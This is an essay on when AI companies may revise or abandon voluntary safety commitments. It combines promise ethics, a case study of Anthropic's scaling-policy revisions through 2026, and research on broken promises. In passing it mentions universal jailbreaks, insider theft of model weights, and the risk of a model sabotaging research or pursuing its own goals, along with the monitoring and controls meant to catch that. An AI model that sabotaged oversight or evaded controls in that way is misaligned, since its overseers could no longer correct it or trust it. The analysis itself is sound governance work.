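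Hobbes held that a bare promise to give something in future, with nothing received in return, does not bind. A company could argue that its voluntary commitments were promises of this kind, even if it made them hoping to attract recruits or customers, because Hobbes still counted something given in the hope of friendship, service or reputation as a gift. But he allowed that a promised gift can bind when something besides the words shows that the giver means to be bound. His example is a prize for the winner of a race. Anyone who didn't want to be held to the offer should not have let the runners run. A company that let people take jobs or sign contracts because of its commitments is arguably in the same position.

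### Who can release the company

The person who receives a promise has a special power to release the promisor from it, as Roth discusses in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*. Hobbes held that people can be freed from an agreement only by performing it or being forgiven. He also argued, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that someone bound only to himself is not bound, because whoever can bind can also release.

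A company that votes to relax its own safety framework comes close to this last case. The vote is enough if the framework was only an internal rule, but if the company also used it to assure other people, its board cannot release the company on their behalf. Employees can give up their own claims but not their colleagues'. The government that received a commitment can give up its claim, though it is less clear that a later government with different priorities can do so for the public. The public has no obvious way to consent, except perhaps through a legislature.

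Some philosophers think that certain commitments have no recipient. According to the encyclopedia, Kyle Fruh treats oaths this way. If a pledge to develop AI safely is more like a doctor's oath than a promise to a friend, perhaps nobody can release the company from it.

Companies often avoid the problem by reserving a right to amend their frameworks, which the Seoul commitments allow if the companies explain the changes. A company that does this can amend its framework without being released from its commitment, but it also shouldn't take credit for a permanent one.

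### What the company still owes

A company that can't deliver exactly what it promised may be able to deliver something just as good. Riedener and Schwind argue in *The Point of Promises* that every valid promise has a point, which is the reason the promisor gave, openly or by implication, for doing the thing for the other person's sake. A substitute keeps the promise only if that reason clearly supports it at least as strongly as it supports what was promised.

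In one example, Eve promises to wear a red jacket so that Joel can spot her in a crowd. She may wear an equally bright yellow coat instead if she tells him in time. In another, Alice promises to meet Brandon at a pub because he has had a bad week. Sending him some records might cheer him up just as much, but he could reasonably prefer her company, so the records are not an acceptable substitute.

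By this test, a company that promised a review by one outside laboratory could use another with the same skill, access and independence. But it could not fund safety research instead of securing its model weights as it had promised, because people who wanted the weights kept safe could reasonably reject the exchange.

The point also applies to what someone still owes after breaking a promise. If Nathan promised his children he would quit smoking for his health and then smoked at a party, he owes them an apology and should not smoke again. Part of a promise can remain due even when the promisor is not to blame. In Riedener and Schwind's example, Norah promised to return a book by Saturday, but it was stolen. She must still return it when she gets it back on Sunday. Likewise, a company that missed its deadline for a safety report should publish the report late if people are still using the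 model.

People who relied on the promise also need enough notice to change their plans and enough explanation to judge whether the company had a choice. Some may deserve compensation. Contract law usually aims to put people where they would have been if the promise had been kept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts*. A company could do something like this for a customer who paid extra for a promised security feature, but not for the public after a catastrophe. For promises about severe risks, a substitute safeguard, such as a delayed or restricted release, therefore matters much more than money.

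### Whether doing half can be worse than doing nothing

Even if a company had promised nothing and was free to do nothing, it might still be wrong for it to do only half of what it could. The philosopher Joe Horton raised a puzzle of this kind in 2017, and Pummer (2019) discusses it in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. Two children are in deadly danger, and a bystander can do nothing, save one child and lose both arms, or save both children and also lose both arms.

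Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one child seems wrong because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. Together, these judgements appear to imply that a bystander who isn't going to save both children ought to save neither, which is hard to accept when a child's life depends on it.

Horton answers that anyone willing to give up their arms can't use that loss as an excuse for not saving both children, and that if they still won't save both, they should save one. Pummer objects that this makes the duty depend oddly on willingness. If two bystanders both keep their arms, only the one who had been willing to lose them has done wrong. Pummer instead proposes that saving only one child is wrong, but that a bystander who is not going to save both is conditionally permitted to save one.

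In the corporate version, a company has a security budget that would pay for closing all ten routes but spends it on closing only eight. That is wrong even if the company was free to spend nothing, though closing eight is still permissible if the company isn't going to close ten. The puzzle depends on the last two routes costing nothing extra to close. If they would cost as much as the first eight put together, stopping at eight may not be wrong.

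Once the company has made a promise, it is no longer free to do nothing. Pummer thinks that a bystander who could save two children without sacrificing anything ought to save both or, failing that, one. A company that has promised to close ten routes and has no good excuse is in a similar position. If it won't close them all, it has a duty, not just permission, to do the next best thing.

Much also depends on what doing nothing would involve. If the model already exists, doing nothing leaves its weights exposed, so some protection is usually better than none. But if a developer has promised not to train a model without adequate safeguards, doing nothing means not training it. Training it with half the safeguards is then less like saving one child and more like another of Pummer's examples, in which a person may say something nice or say nothing but may not say something nasty, and so should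 keep quiet if they aren't going to say something nice. Likewise, a developer that can't provide the promised safeguards should not train the model, unless it can show that holding back would leave people in more danger.

### The case against making exceptions

On a strict view, a company should keep its commitments to the letter, even when breaking one looks better in a particular case. The best argument for this is that the company would otherwise decide for itself whether its promise had become too burdensome to keep. Hobbes thought that agreements based on trust break down in much the same situation, where people are "judges of the justness of their own fears" with no authority above them.

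The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of promises, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strengthens the argument. Raz thinks a promise gives the person who makes it a reason to keep it and a second reason to disregard most of the considerations against keeping it. A company that reconsiders the cost whenever a commitment becomes inconvenient is behaving much as it would have without the promise.

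Even fairly honest managers could make many bad exceptions. Suppose a company considers 100 exceptions, of which only five are justified. The managers approve all five, but because the company gains from exceptions, they also approve one in ten of the other 95. They therefore grant 14 or 15 exceptions, about two thirds of them unjustified. A rule against all exceptions would do better unless refusing a justified exception did nearly twice as much harm as granting an unjustified one.

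Exceptions can also compound. If each revision of a policy keeps 90% of the previous version's protection, every change looks small, but less than half of the original protection is left after seven revisions. Rivals may treat each change as permission to make their own.

The strict view is wrong when keeping a promise exactly as worded no longer helps anyone. Riedener and Schwind imagine that Leo promises a model ship to Karen, who collects them. She then loses interest in the hobby, sells her collection and wants the ship for firewood. Leo no longer has to give it to her. Similarly, a company that promised to run a particular test gains nothing by continuing once the test results no longer provide information about the risk, and should look for a better test.

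But the company shouldn't be the only judge of whether a promise has lost its point. In another of Riedener and Schwind's cases, Rose promises to help at the baptism of Sam's daughter and then becomes an atheist. She still owes Sam her help if he could reasonably still believe in baptism while knowing the arguments that convinced her. An AI company whose executives now think the risks are smaller than they once feared is in Rose's position. It may drop a safeguard for that reason only if the people it assured could not reasonably disagree given the same evidence.

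This keeps most of the strict view's advantages while allowing some exceptions. If an outside judge in the earlier example approved all five justified exceptions and only one in fifty of the others, about two unjustified exceptions would get through instead of nine or ten. Writing the exceptions in advance, before anyone knows who will gain from them, could help in a similar way.

### Questions to ask before deciding

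A company can work through the following questions in order. Full compliance is the default, and the company needs evidence to justify doing less.

1. Is full compliance impossible, or only expensive? The company needs an engineering assessment from someone who doesn't gain from the answer, a cost estimate, and a record of when it first knew of the obstacle. If it knew about the cost when it made the promise, that cost is a poor excuse.
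2. Can the people who received the promise release the company, and have they? This requires a list of who received which assurance, and consent from those who knew what they were giving up. Silence isn't consent.
3. What would happen if the company held back altogether? For a promise about training or release, the company should estimate the risk of not going ahead as well as the risk of going ahead with weaker safeguards. A forecast that rivals would do the same thing anyway needs evidence about those rivals.
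4. How much protection would the feasible part provide? For security, the best evidence is a trial attack on the partly protected system by people who know which parts are missing. An attack by people who don't know could make a threshold commitment look proportional.
5. Could the feasible part do harm without the rest? Staff should write down what they would relax because of it, such as basic safeguards on models that pass a test, and then check whether the partial version is good enough to justify relaxing anything.
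6. Is there a substitute that the people who relied on the promise could not reasonably reject? The company should ask some of them, including critics, before it commits itself to the substitute.
7. What do those people need now? The company should find out which decisions they have yet to make, and by when, because a warning that arrives after a contract is signed or a law has failed to pass is of little use.
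8. Would someone with nothing to gain reach the same decision? The company should give that person its written reasons and the original text of the commitment, as well as the latest version. It should also set a date for reconsidering the exception, with full compliance resuming on that date unless the company can make the case again.

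## A worked case: Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's promise to hold back any model it could not make safe is a good test case for these questions because the company has published every version of the policy that contained it. Anthropic made the promise in September 2023, revised the policy three times, and withdrew the promise in February 2026. Nine months later it delayed training a new model anyway, and called the delay voluntary.

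### The promise and its first revisions

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the 2023 original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Because this covered training as well as release, Anthropic was promising to pause if it wanted to train such a model before the safeguards were ready.

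Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the one before. It specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later. Anthropic has since said it recognised at the time that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, but hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the old promise as one that applied whatever other developers did. That makes the promise sound a little firmer than it was, because from October 2024 a footnote let Anthropic consider lowering its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

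Version 2.0, also from October 2024, kept the promise but changed how Anthropic would decide when it applied. The company had named its tests in advance and kept a fixed margin between its current models and the dangerous level. Now it would argue case by case that a model was far enough from that level. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. A model's ability to spread and sustain itself without human help would now trigger further evaluation rather than automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic had some good reasons for these changes; for example, testing every three months had taken staff away from designing better tests. In the same update, it admitted a few procedural lapses under the first version.

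In March 2025, version 2.1 removed a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company developed models at the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct groups. But the commitment would also have forced the company to specify, by a certain point, what would count as reaching the upper levels, which were still undefined. Without it, the promise not to train unsafe models could stay in the policy unchanged while it became less clear when Anthropic would have to act on it.

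### The narrower security standard of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed the security standard for ASL-3, the level it first put into effect later that month. It amended a footnote about insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who might steal the model weights. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard covered. The new one excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders.

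Until 14 May, the only insiders the standard excluded were therefore those who were both highly skilled and under a state's influence. After that, it excluded insiders who met either condition. On the explicit wording, Anthropic no longer promised to guard against a skilled engineer who planned to steal a model alone, or an employee with no special skills who was being blackmailed by a foreign government.

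Anthropic argued that its models did not warrant the extra protection. Its chemical and biological concern was that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting a model to ignore its restrictions on any topic, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. For models that could automate AI research, it mainly worried that the AI itself might sabotage the company's work.

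This is a reasonable argument about which danger is more likely. But a thief who posted the weights online would also give many people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic did not address this in its changelog. It also did not point to any new evidence about insiders.

Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it had to meet it, which makes the change harder to judge. A company would publish this footnote if it realised that its standard was stricter than the threat required, but also if it realised that it was about to miss the standard. Anthropic disclosed the change when it made it, and called it a minor revision, but outsiders never learned whether it could have met the original standard.

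### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. The table sets out the main differences.

| Change | Provision |
|---|---|
| Removed | The promise not to train or deploy a model unless safeguards kept its risk acceptable |
| Removed | Fixed lists of required controls for future, more capable models |
| Kept | The existing ASL-3 protections, at the same strength or greater |
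| Kept | A senior employee responsible for the policy, and a way for staff to report breaches anonymously |
| Added | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| Added | A public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments |
| Added | Approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when Anthropic justifies a decision largely by the risks its rivals already pose |
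| Added | Promises to delay that depend on what competitors are doing |

The document still includes much of what the old promise required, but as recommendations. Anthropic recommends that any developer of a highly dangerous model make a strong argument that the model will not cause a catastrophe. It says it will work towards this standard but "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally".

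The promises that depend on competitors, set out in an appendix, are all that remains of the commitment to pause. They apply to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic's working test would be whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

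| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Yes, until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained or it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Yes, until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead | No |
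| It cannot tell what its competitors are doing | Not on the wording, though it will use its best judgement |
| Its model falls short of "highly capable" | No |

Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any much better safeguard that a rival introduced, if it could do so at similar cost. It said it would not necessarily delay anything while making that effort.

The third row matters most because it covers the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite, in which it expected it might be racing less careful rivals. Anthropic no longer promises to stop in that situation, and one careless competitor is enough to release it, however careful the others are. Uncertainty also favours continuing, because the first two promises require clear or strong evidence about other companies. Anthropic conceded in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which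 situation it is in.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: the evidence about risk was too ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

The inconclusive biology tests and laboratory trial described earlier suggest that the ambiguity was real. But by Anthropic's own account, when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. The uncertainty therefore did not stop Anthropic from keeping its promise, though it did weaken its case that other companies and governments should act too. That is a good reason to say that the policy had failed to build a consensus, but a weaker reason to withdraw the promise.

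On Hobbes's view, people should not be excused by obstacles they could have raised before promising, so it matters that the political climate changed after 2023. Anthropic reported that governments had moved slowly and that policy now favoured competitiveness and economic growth. It also counted some successes, including laws in California and New York that require developers to publish safety frameworks. Those laws do not provide the help it had hoped for, such as government support in protecting model weights.

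Anthropic's example of an unreachable safeguard was SL5, the security level that RAND, a research organisation, judged not currently possible. But for the two most demanding thresholds where version 3.0 names a security level, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower. Anthropic had also never fully defined its own upper levels, so readers cannot check whether the old policy would have required SL5.

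Even if nobody could build the safeguards, Anthropic could have kept its promise by not training the model. So the argument for withdrawing it has to be that stopping would do more harm than good.

Anthropic did argue that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public. As an invented example, suppose that other companies' models carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that Anthropic would add 2 percentage points by continuing without the promised safeguards. Continuing would then lower the total risk only if Anthropic's research and example cut the risk from other companies by more than a fifth, to below 8%.

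That might be true, but Anthropic is badly placed to judge it, since it gains from continuing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can pull others towards better practices more strongly, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic relies on this argument to go ahead when the risk across the industry is high, the new policy does at least require it to publish its analysis of competitors and describe what it has done to press for regulation.

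Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made a fuller case for the rewrite, arguing that requirements nobody could meet had distorted the company's assessment of risk. If finding a model dangerous would force the company to stop indefinitely, the people assessing it are under pressure to decide that it is not quite dangerous yet, or that a weak safeguard is good enough. The promise then no longer constrains the company in practice, and its risk assessments are no longer honest.

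An episode two weeks before the rewrite shows both the pressure and one way to relieve it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said it had determined that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that this possibility was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than the previous one, so less depended on that determination.

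That approach works only when the company can act as if the threshold has been crossed. It cannot do so if it has no way to put the required safeguard in place, and Karnofsky's argument is strongest in those cases. But Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and let someone outside the company decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 also does not remove the pressure entirely, because a finding that a model is "highly capable" can still oblige Anthropic to delay.

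### The critics' case

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. His account is secondhand, but Anthropic's own documents make it easy to believe. The company called the policy a "public commitment" in 2025. When it loosened the testing rules in October 2024, it said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. An employee who had followed each revision would have seen the company change the details but keep and reaffirm the central promise, so "binding" was a fair summary of what the company had published.

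It is harder to tell whether people acted on the promise. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had recruited thousands of people, and that many had joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. So people take jobs at Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and the company encourages this and uses it to press rivals.

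Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, cautions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to seem a good fit may name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei also does not say how many recruits had the promise to pause in mind. A survey of people hired between September 2023 and February 2026 could show how many did, especially if someone other than Anthropic ran it. Some staff probably relied on the promise, but there is no good estimate yet of how many.

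Other critics argue that the commitment was never a real promise, because the company could change it whenever it liked. Anthropic has said that it always intended the policy to be a "living document", and its board can amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On this view, Anthropic was wrong to accept credit in 2023 for a firmer commitment than its policy contained.

This objection goes too far. A tenant who can end a lease with two months' notice still owes rent for those two months. Likewise, a company that may amend its policy only by a public procedure is bound by the policy until it has completed that procedure. The value of such a promise depends heavily on how much notice the company must give.

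Anthropic did badly here because it announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and put it into effect the same day. That version only requires Anthropic to publish a change on or before the date it takes effect. Employees who opposed the change and legislators who had taken the old promise into account had no public period in which to argue against it. The company had spent long enough on the problem to produce a comprehensive rewrite, so it could probably have published a draft a month or two earlier with little downside.

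In another sense the announcement was early. Anthropic said that it was restructuring the policy before it reached the levels where the old requirements would have become a problem, and that the race it feared had not yet arisen. People who relied on the promise could at least adjust before Anthropic trained a model that the old policy would have forbidden. But they had to take the company's word for how far off such a model was, and two weeks earlier Anthropic had said that one important threshold was getting hard to rule out.

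Mowshowitz thought withdrawing the promise openly was better than silently breaching it, but that Anthropic had still broken a promise. That charge seems right for anyone the company had personally assured, such as a recruit who asked about the policy before accepting a job, because the board could not waive that person's claim. It seems too strong for someone who had only read the published policy and could see that the company revised it regularly. That reader can still fairly complain that Anthropic withdrew the promise without notice after giving every impression that it meant to keep it.

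### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Two of these revisions changed the definition of a "highly capable" model, and the remaining promises to delay depend on that definition.

Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress itself, not in researchers' productivity. The two can differ a lot, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in July, gives an example. If AI systems normally improve by a factor of nine in a year, counting both computing power and better methods, then doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, a factor of 81.

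Version 3.4 also sets out two ways to meet the definition. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled, probably because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. The company said it would not count steady or slowing progress, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because such a trend might well continue without speeding up. This may be sensible, but AI could then be doing most of the work of building new AI without the second test being met.

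In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI's own help was much of the reason. METR had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, reports the estimate. The estimate does not by itself meet the definition, which concerns AI capabilities in general and compares their progress with the fastest sustained progress seen before AI contributed much to research.

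That same month, Anthropic said it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story. If this was the part about automated research, the promises that depend on competitors could now apply. They still wouldn't require a delay while a rival with weak safeguards was close behind.

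Version 3.3, in May, raised one part of the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and lowered another. Previously, a model only had to give a capable team significant help. Now it must be able to replace one of the few hundred or so specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. But the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19, whereas the February version specified far greater damage.

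In April, Anthropic also responded to readers who had found version 3.0 unclear on pausing by adding that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had prevented it from pausing. That is correct, but it also means the new sentence adds no obligation, because the company can strongly consider pausing and then carry on.

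### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed work on its next model. News accounts differed on what it had delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported a six-week delay to a model's public release, with limits on its use by employees. WPXI reported a delay to training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN story published by Scripps News, reported a pause in releases and a separate delay to training.

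In the passage of his essay that Johnson quotes, Amodei describes a pause in general releases and a delay to full internal use, but doesn't say that either lasted six weeks. His post announcing the essay, which Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces, applies the "at least six weeks" to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic had therefore held back pretraining as well as general releases and full internal use.

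| What Anthropic delayed | Which models | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| General release | New frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |
| Full internal use | One frontier model | While it tested further and strengthened monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining | The next frontier model | From November to January, or later if safety progress is unsatisfactory |

Anthropic had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training its next generation of models. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the training delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal and fixed more than 18,000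 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, although it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

### How much a voluntary delay proves

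The delay weakens any claim that a company in Anthropic's position would lose too much ground by stopping on its own. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up about half of it. Google had released four new models since mid-October, so Anthropic was not waiting for its rivals to slow down too. Anthropic may recover some of the lost ground, since smaller research projects continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

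An earlier delay may be stronger evidence. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, cites the delay to suggest that Anthropic made too much of the six weeks. But the delay also suggests that Anthropic was willing to make a larger sacrifice soon after withdrawing its promise, when few outsiders were watching.

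In version 3.0, Anthropic warned of a pause that might last indefinitely while less careful companies took over. Neither case quite fits that description. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but a company can consistently believe that and delay a model for six weeks. Still, Anthropic had options between an indefinite pause and none at all, and could have kept a promise to delay for a limited period.

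As Tech Trenches points out, outsiders cannot independently confirm the dates. They did not see the original November schedule and will not see training begin. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October share filing that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something.

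It is also hard to know how much the company gave up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and the model it delayed had no customers yet. Anthropic's share price rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement, but funds that track a major share index also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors approved.

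The larger problem is that nobody can say what would count as Anthropic breaking its word, because it will start training once it judges its own progress on safety satisfactory. Under the 2023 promise, employees and outsiders could at least argue about whether the required safeguards were in place, though the answer would not always have been clear because Anthropic had written so little about its higher levels. If training begins in January with safeguards that an outside expert would consider inadequate, Anthropic will have broken no published rule about when training may start.

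For the same reason, one delay is a poor guide to the next. A company that chooses to be careful when it expects to lose six weeks may choose differently when it expects to lose a year or a major customer. A commitment is meant to settle that choice before anyone knows how much the company would lose by keeping it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, made a similar point about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

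Amodei largely agrees that voluntary steps are not enough, and argues that only a law can ensure all developers comply. He believes AI can be built safely, but has also made a new promise that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice if that belief were false. Anthropic has not said what evidence would change its mind, whereas in its 2023 promise it at least named dangerous abilities and tied them to safeguards.

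Before the current delay ends, Anthropic could publish the standard it wants to meet, in as much detail as security allows. It could also let an outside evaluator report whether it had met that standard on the day training began. Outsiders could then tell whether the company had waited until its safeguards were ready or only until January.

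## How people react to broken and partly kept promises

Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause and explained why. A company deciding whether to do the same will want to know whether candour reduces trust or protects it. Psychologists and political scientists have studied similar questions by asking students and online volunteers to play small games or judge people in invented stories. Their results mostly favour admitting a shortfall and giving a good reason for it, but are less encouraging when the shortfall looks deliberate. None of these experiments involved an AI company.

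### Keeping half a promise

In 2014 Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley published several experiments on promises that people broke, kept or exceeded. Chicago Booth, the business school where Epley works, describes one in which 60 students earned money for each puzzle solved, up to 40, but didn't have time to finish alone. Each student's partner promised to solve ten, then solved five, ten or 15, as the researchers had secretly instructed.

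A partner who solved five had partly kept the promise, and the student still had five more finished puzzles than they would have had alone. Gneezy and Epley predicted that people would penalise someone for falling short of a promise but would not reward them for exceeding it. They found this pattern with hypothetical, remembered and real promises, according to the paper's abstract, which CME Outfitters reposted.

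Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* charts participants' happiness on a scale from −5 to 5. They rated a broken promise at about −3, a kept one at 4 and an exceeded one at 3. When they looked back later, the ratings were about −2, 3 and 3.5. Time reported that people also see someone who breaks a promise as more selfish and less fair, but appreciate it when someone exceeds an expectation that didn't come from a promise.

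A company that can deliver only half of a safeguard may therefore get a much better reception if it promised only half. That gives companies a reason to promise less, which could be bad for safety if they need a demanding promise to build even the first half.

The finding about exceeding promises is the weaker one. If the 60 students were split evenly, each group had 20 people, too few to rule out that exceeding a promise earns a modest reward. A blogger at Big Think complained that the paper "in reality found very little". The puzzle experiment also can't show whether a half-kept promise is better received than no promise, because every partner promised ten.

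### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

How people respond to an apology depends on what they think went wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 students a video of an accountant's job interview. The interviewer said the accountant had filed an incorrect tax return for a client in her last job. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence), and others that she had done it on purpose (a failure of integrity). She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

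In a second study, with 444 other students, the researchers added an official ruling on whether she was guilty. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, where higher is better. The last two columns cover only the students who learned that she was guilty.

| Accusation and reply | Her integrity, guilt unknown | Would hire her, guilt unknown | Her integrity, guilt proved | Would hire her, guilt proved |
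|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacked knowledge, apologised | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Lacked knowledge, denied it | 4.3 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Did it on purpose, apologised | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Did it on purpose, denied it | 4.4 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

While the job candidate's guilt was unknown, apologising worked better than denial if she was accused of lacking knowledge, and denial worked better if she was accused of a deliberate act. The pattern was strong for her perceived integrity (a standardised effect of 0.44 in the first study) and weaker for hiring (0.20).

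Kim and colleagues explain the difference by how people interpret a single event. Most people assume that a skilled person sometimes fails, so they conclude little about skill from one failure and take an apology as a sign that the person will do better. But they assume that an honest person never cheats, so they treat one admitted act of cheating as proof of dishonesty. Later honesty does little to change their minds, since dishonest people also behave honestly when it suits them.

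Denying a deliberate failure works badly once the truth comes out. When the job candidate was shown to be guilty, denying a deliberate act left her integrity rating about the same as apologising did and cut her hiring score from 4.1 to 2.8. If a company knows it broke a promise, denying it also means lying to the people it has already let down. More worryingly, on most measures, students punished a proven lie about a deliberate act hardly more than an honest admission. Kim and colleagues concluded that managers may need to create stronger incentives for honesty.

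*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found in two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, that refusing to comment was a poor response to both kinds of failure. Like an apology, silence does nothing to dispel the suspicion of guilt, and like a denial, it gives no sign that the person will improve.

An AI company's shortfall can look like a failure of competence, such as failing to protect model weights against the most capable state attackers, which nobody yet knows how to do. It can also look like a failure of integrity, such as refusing a safety team the computing power it was promised. But many cases are ambiguous, and the experiment used the same act, a wrong tax return, for both categories. This gives a company more reason to describe a choice as an inability. If internal records later show that executives refused to fund the work, people will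 see both a deliberate failure and a false excuse for it.

Neither reply fully restored trust. In a pilot study with 71 students, the accusation of deliberate misfiling cut the accountant's integrity rating from 5.1 to 2.1. In the main study, the rating after a denial was only 4.4. The two studies used different groups of students, so the comparison is rough.

### Whether trust recovers

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, tracked trust over seven rounds of a game with 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. If they passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers had in fact fixed the partner's moves in advance, so that the partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round.

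Half the participants received a note before each of the first two rounds saying that the partner would return $12. The partner broke these promises, which the researchers call deception. The other half saw the same bad behaviour but had received no promise. Before the third round, some participants in each half received an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, or both.

Among people who received no later message, those who had been promised $12 were slower to trust the partner again. By the sixth round, after both groups had seen three rounds of fair play, they were about 36 percentage points less likely to pass the money than people who had received no promise. A model fitted to the results puts the long-run gap at 37 points, but the game was short and the margin of error is wide, so the paper's phrase "never fully recovers" overstates the evidence.

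If the partner had not already broken a promise, a new one raised the chance of passing by 58 percentage points in the third round, 35 in the fourth and 15 in the fifth. After that, the partner's good behaviour was enough by itself. If the partner had broken a promise, the third-round increase was 51 points smaller, leaving only about 7 points. A company that replaces a broken commitment with a new one will probably get little credit until people have seen it keep the new one.

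The apology on its own had no significant effect. This seems to conflict with the accountant study, but the accountant's apology included an assurance that the mistake would not happen again, and Schweitzer and colleagues tested the two separately. The apology they tested also included no explanation or offer to make up the loss, so a fuller one might have worked.

Deception paid only in the early rounds. Averaged over the different messages, a partner who made false promises would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for one who made none. In the next four rounds, the deceptive partner would have earned $3.95 a round and the other $6.48. Over all six rounds, the deceptive partner would have earned about $40 and the other about $43.

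Trust was easier to rebuild in the game than it would often be in real life. Participants learned what the partner would have returned even when they refused to pass the money, so every fair act counted. When outsiders can't see what an AI company does, as with the security of its model weights, good behaviour can restore trust only if someone credible can inspect it and report on it.

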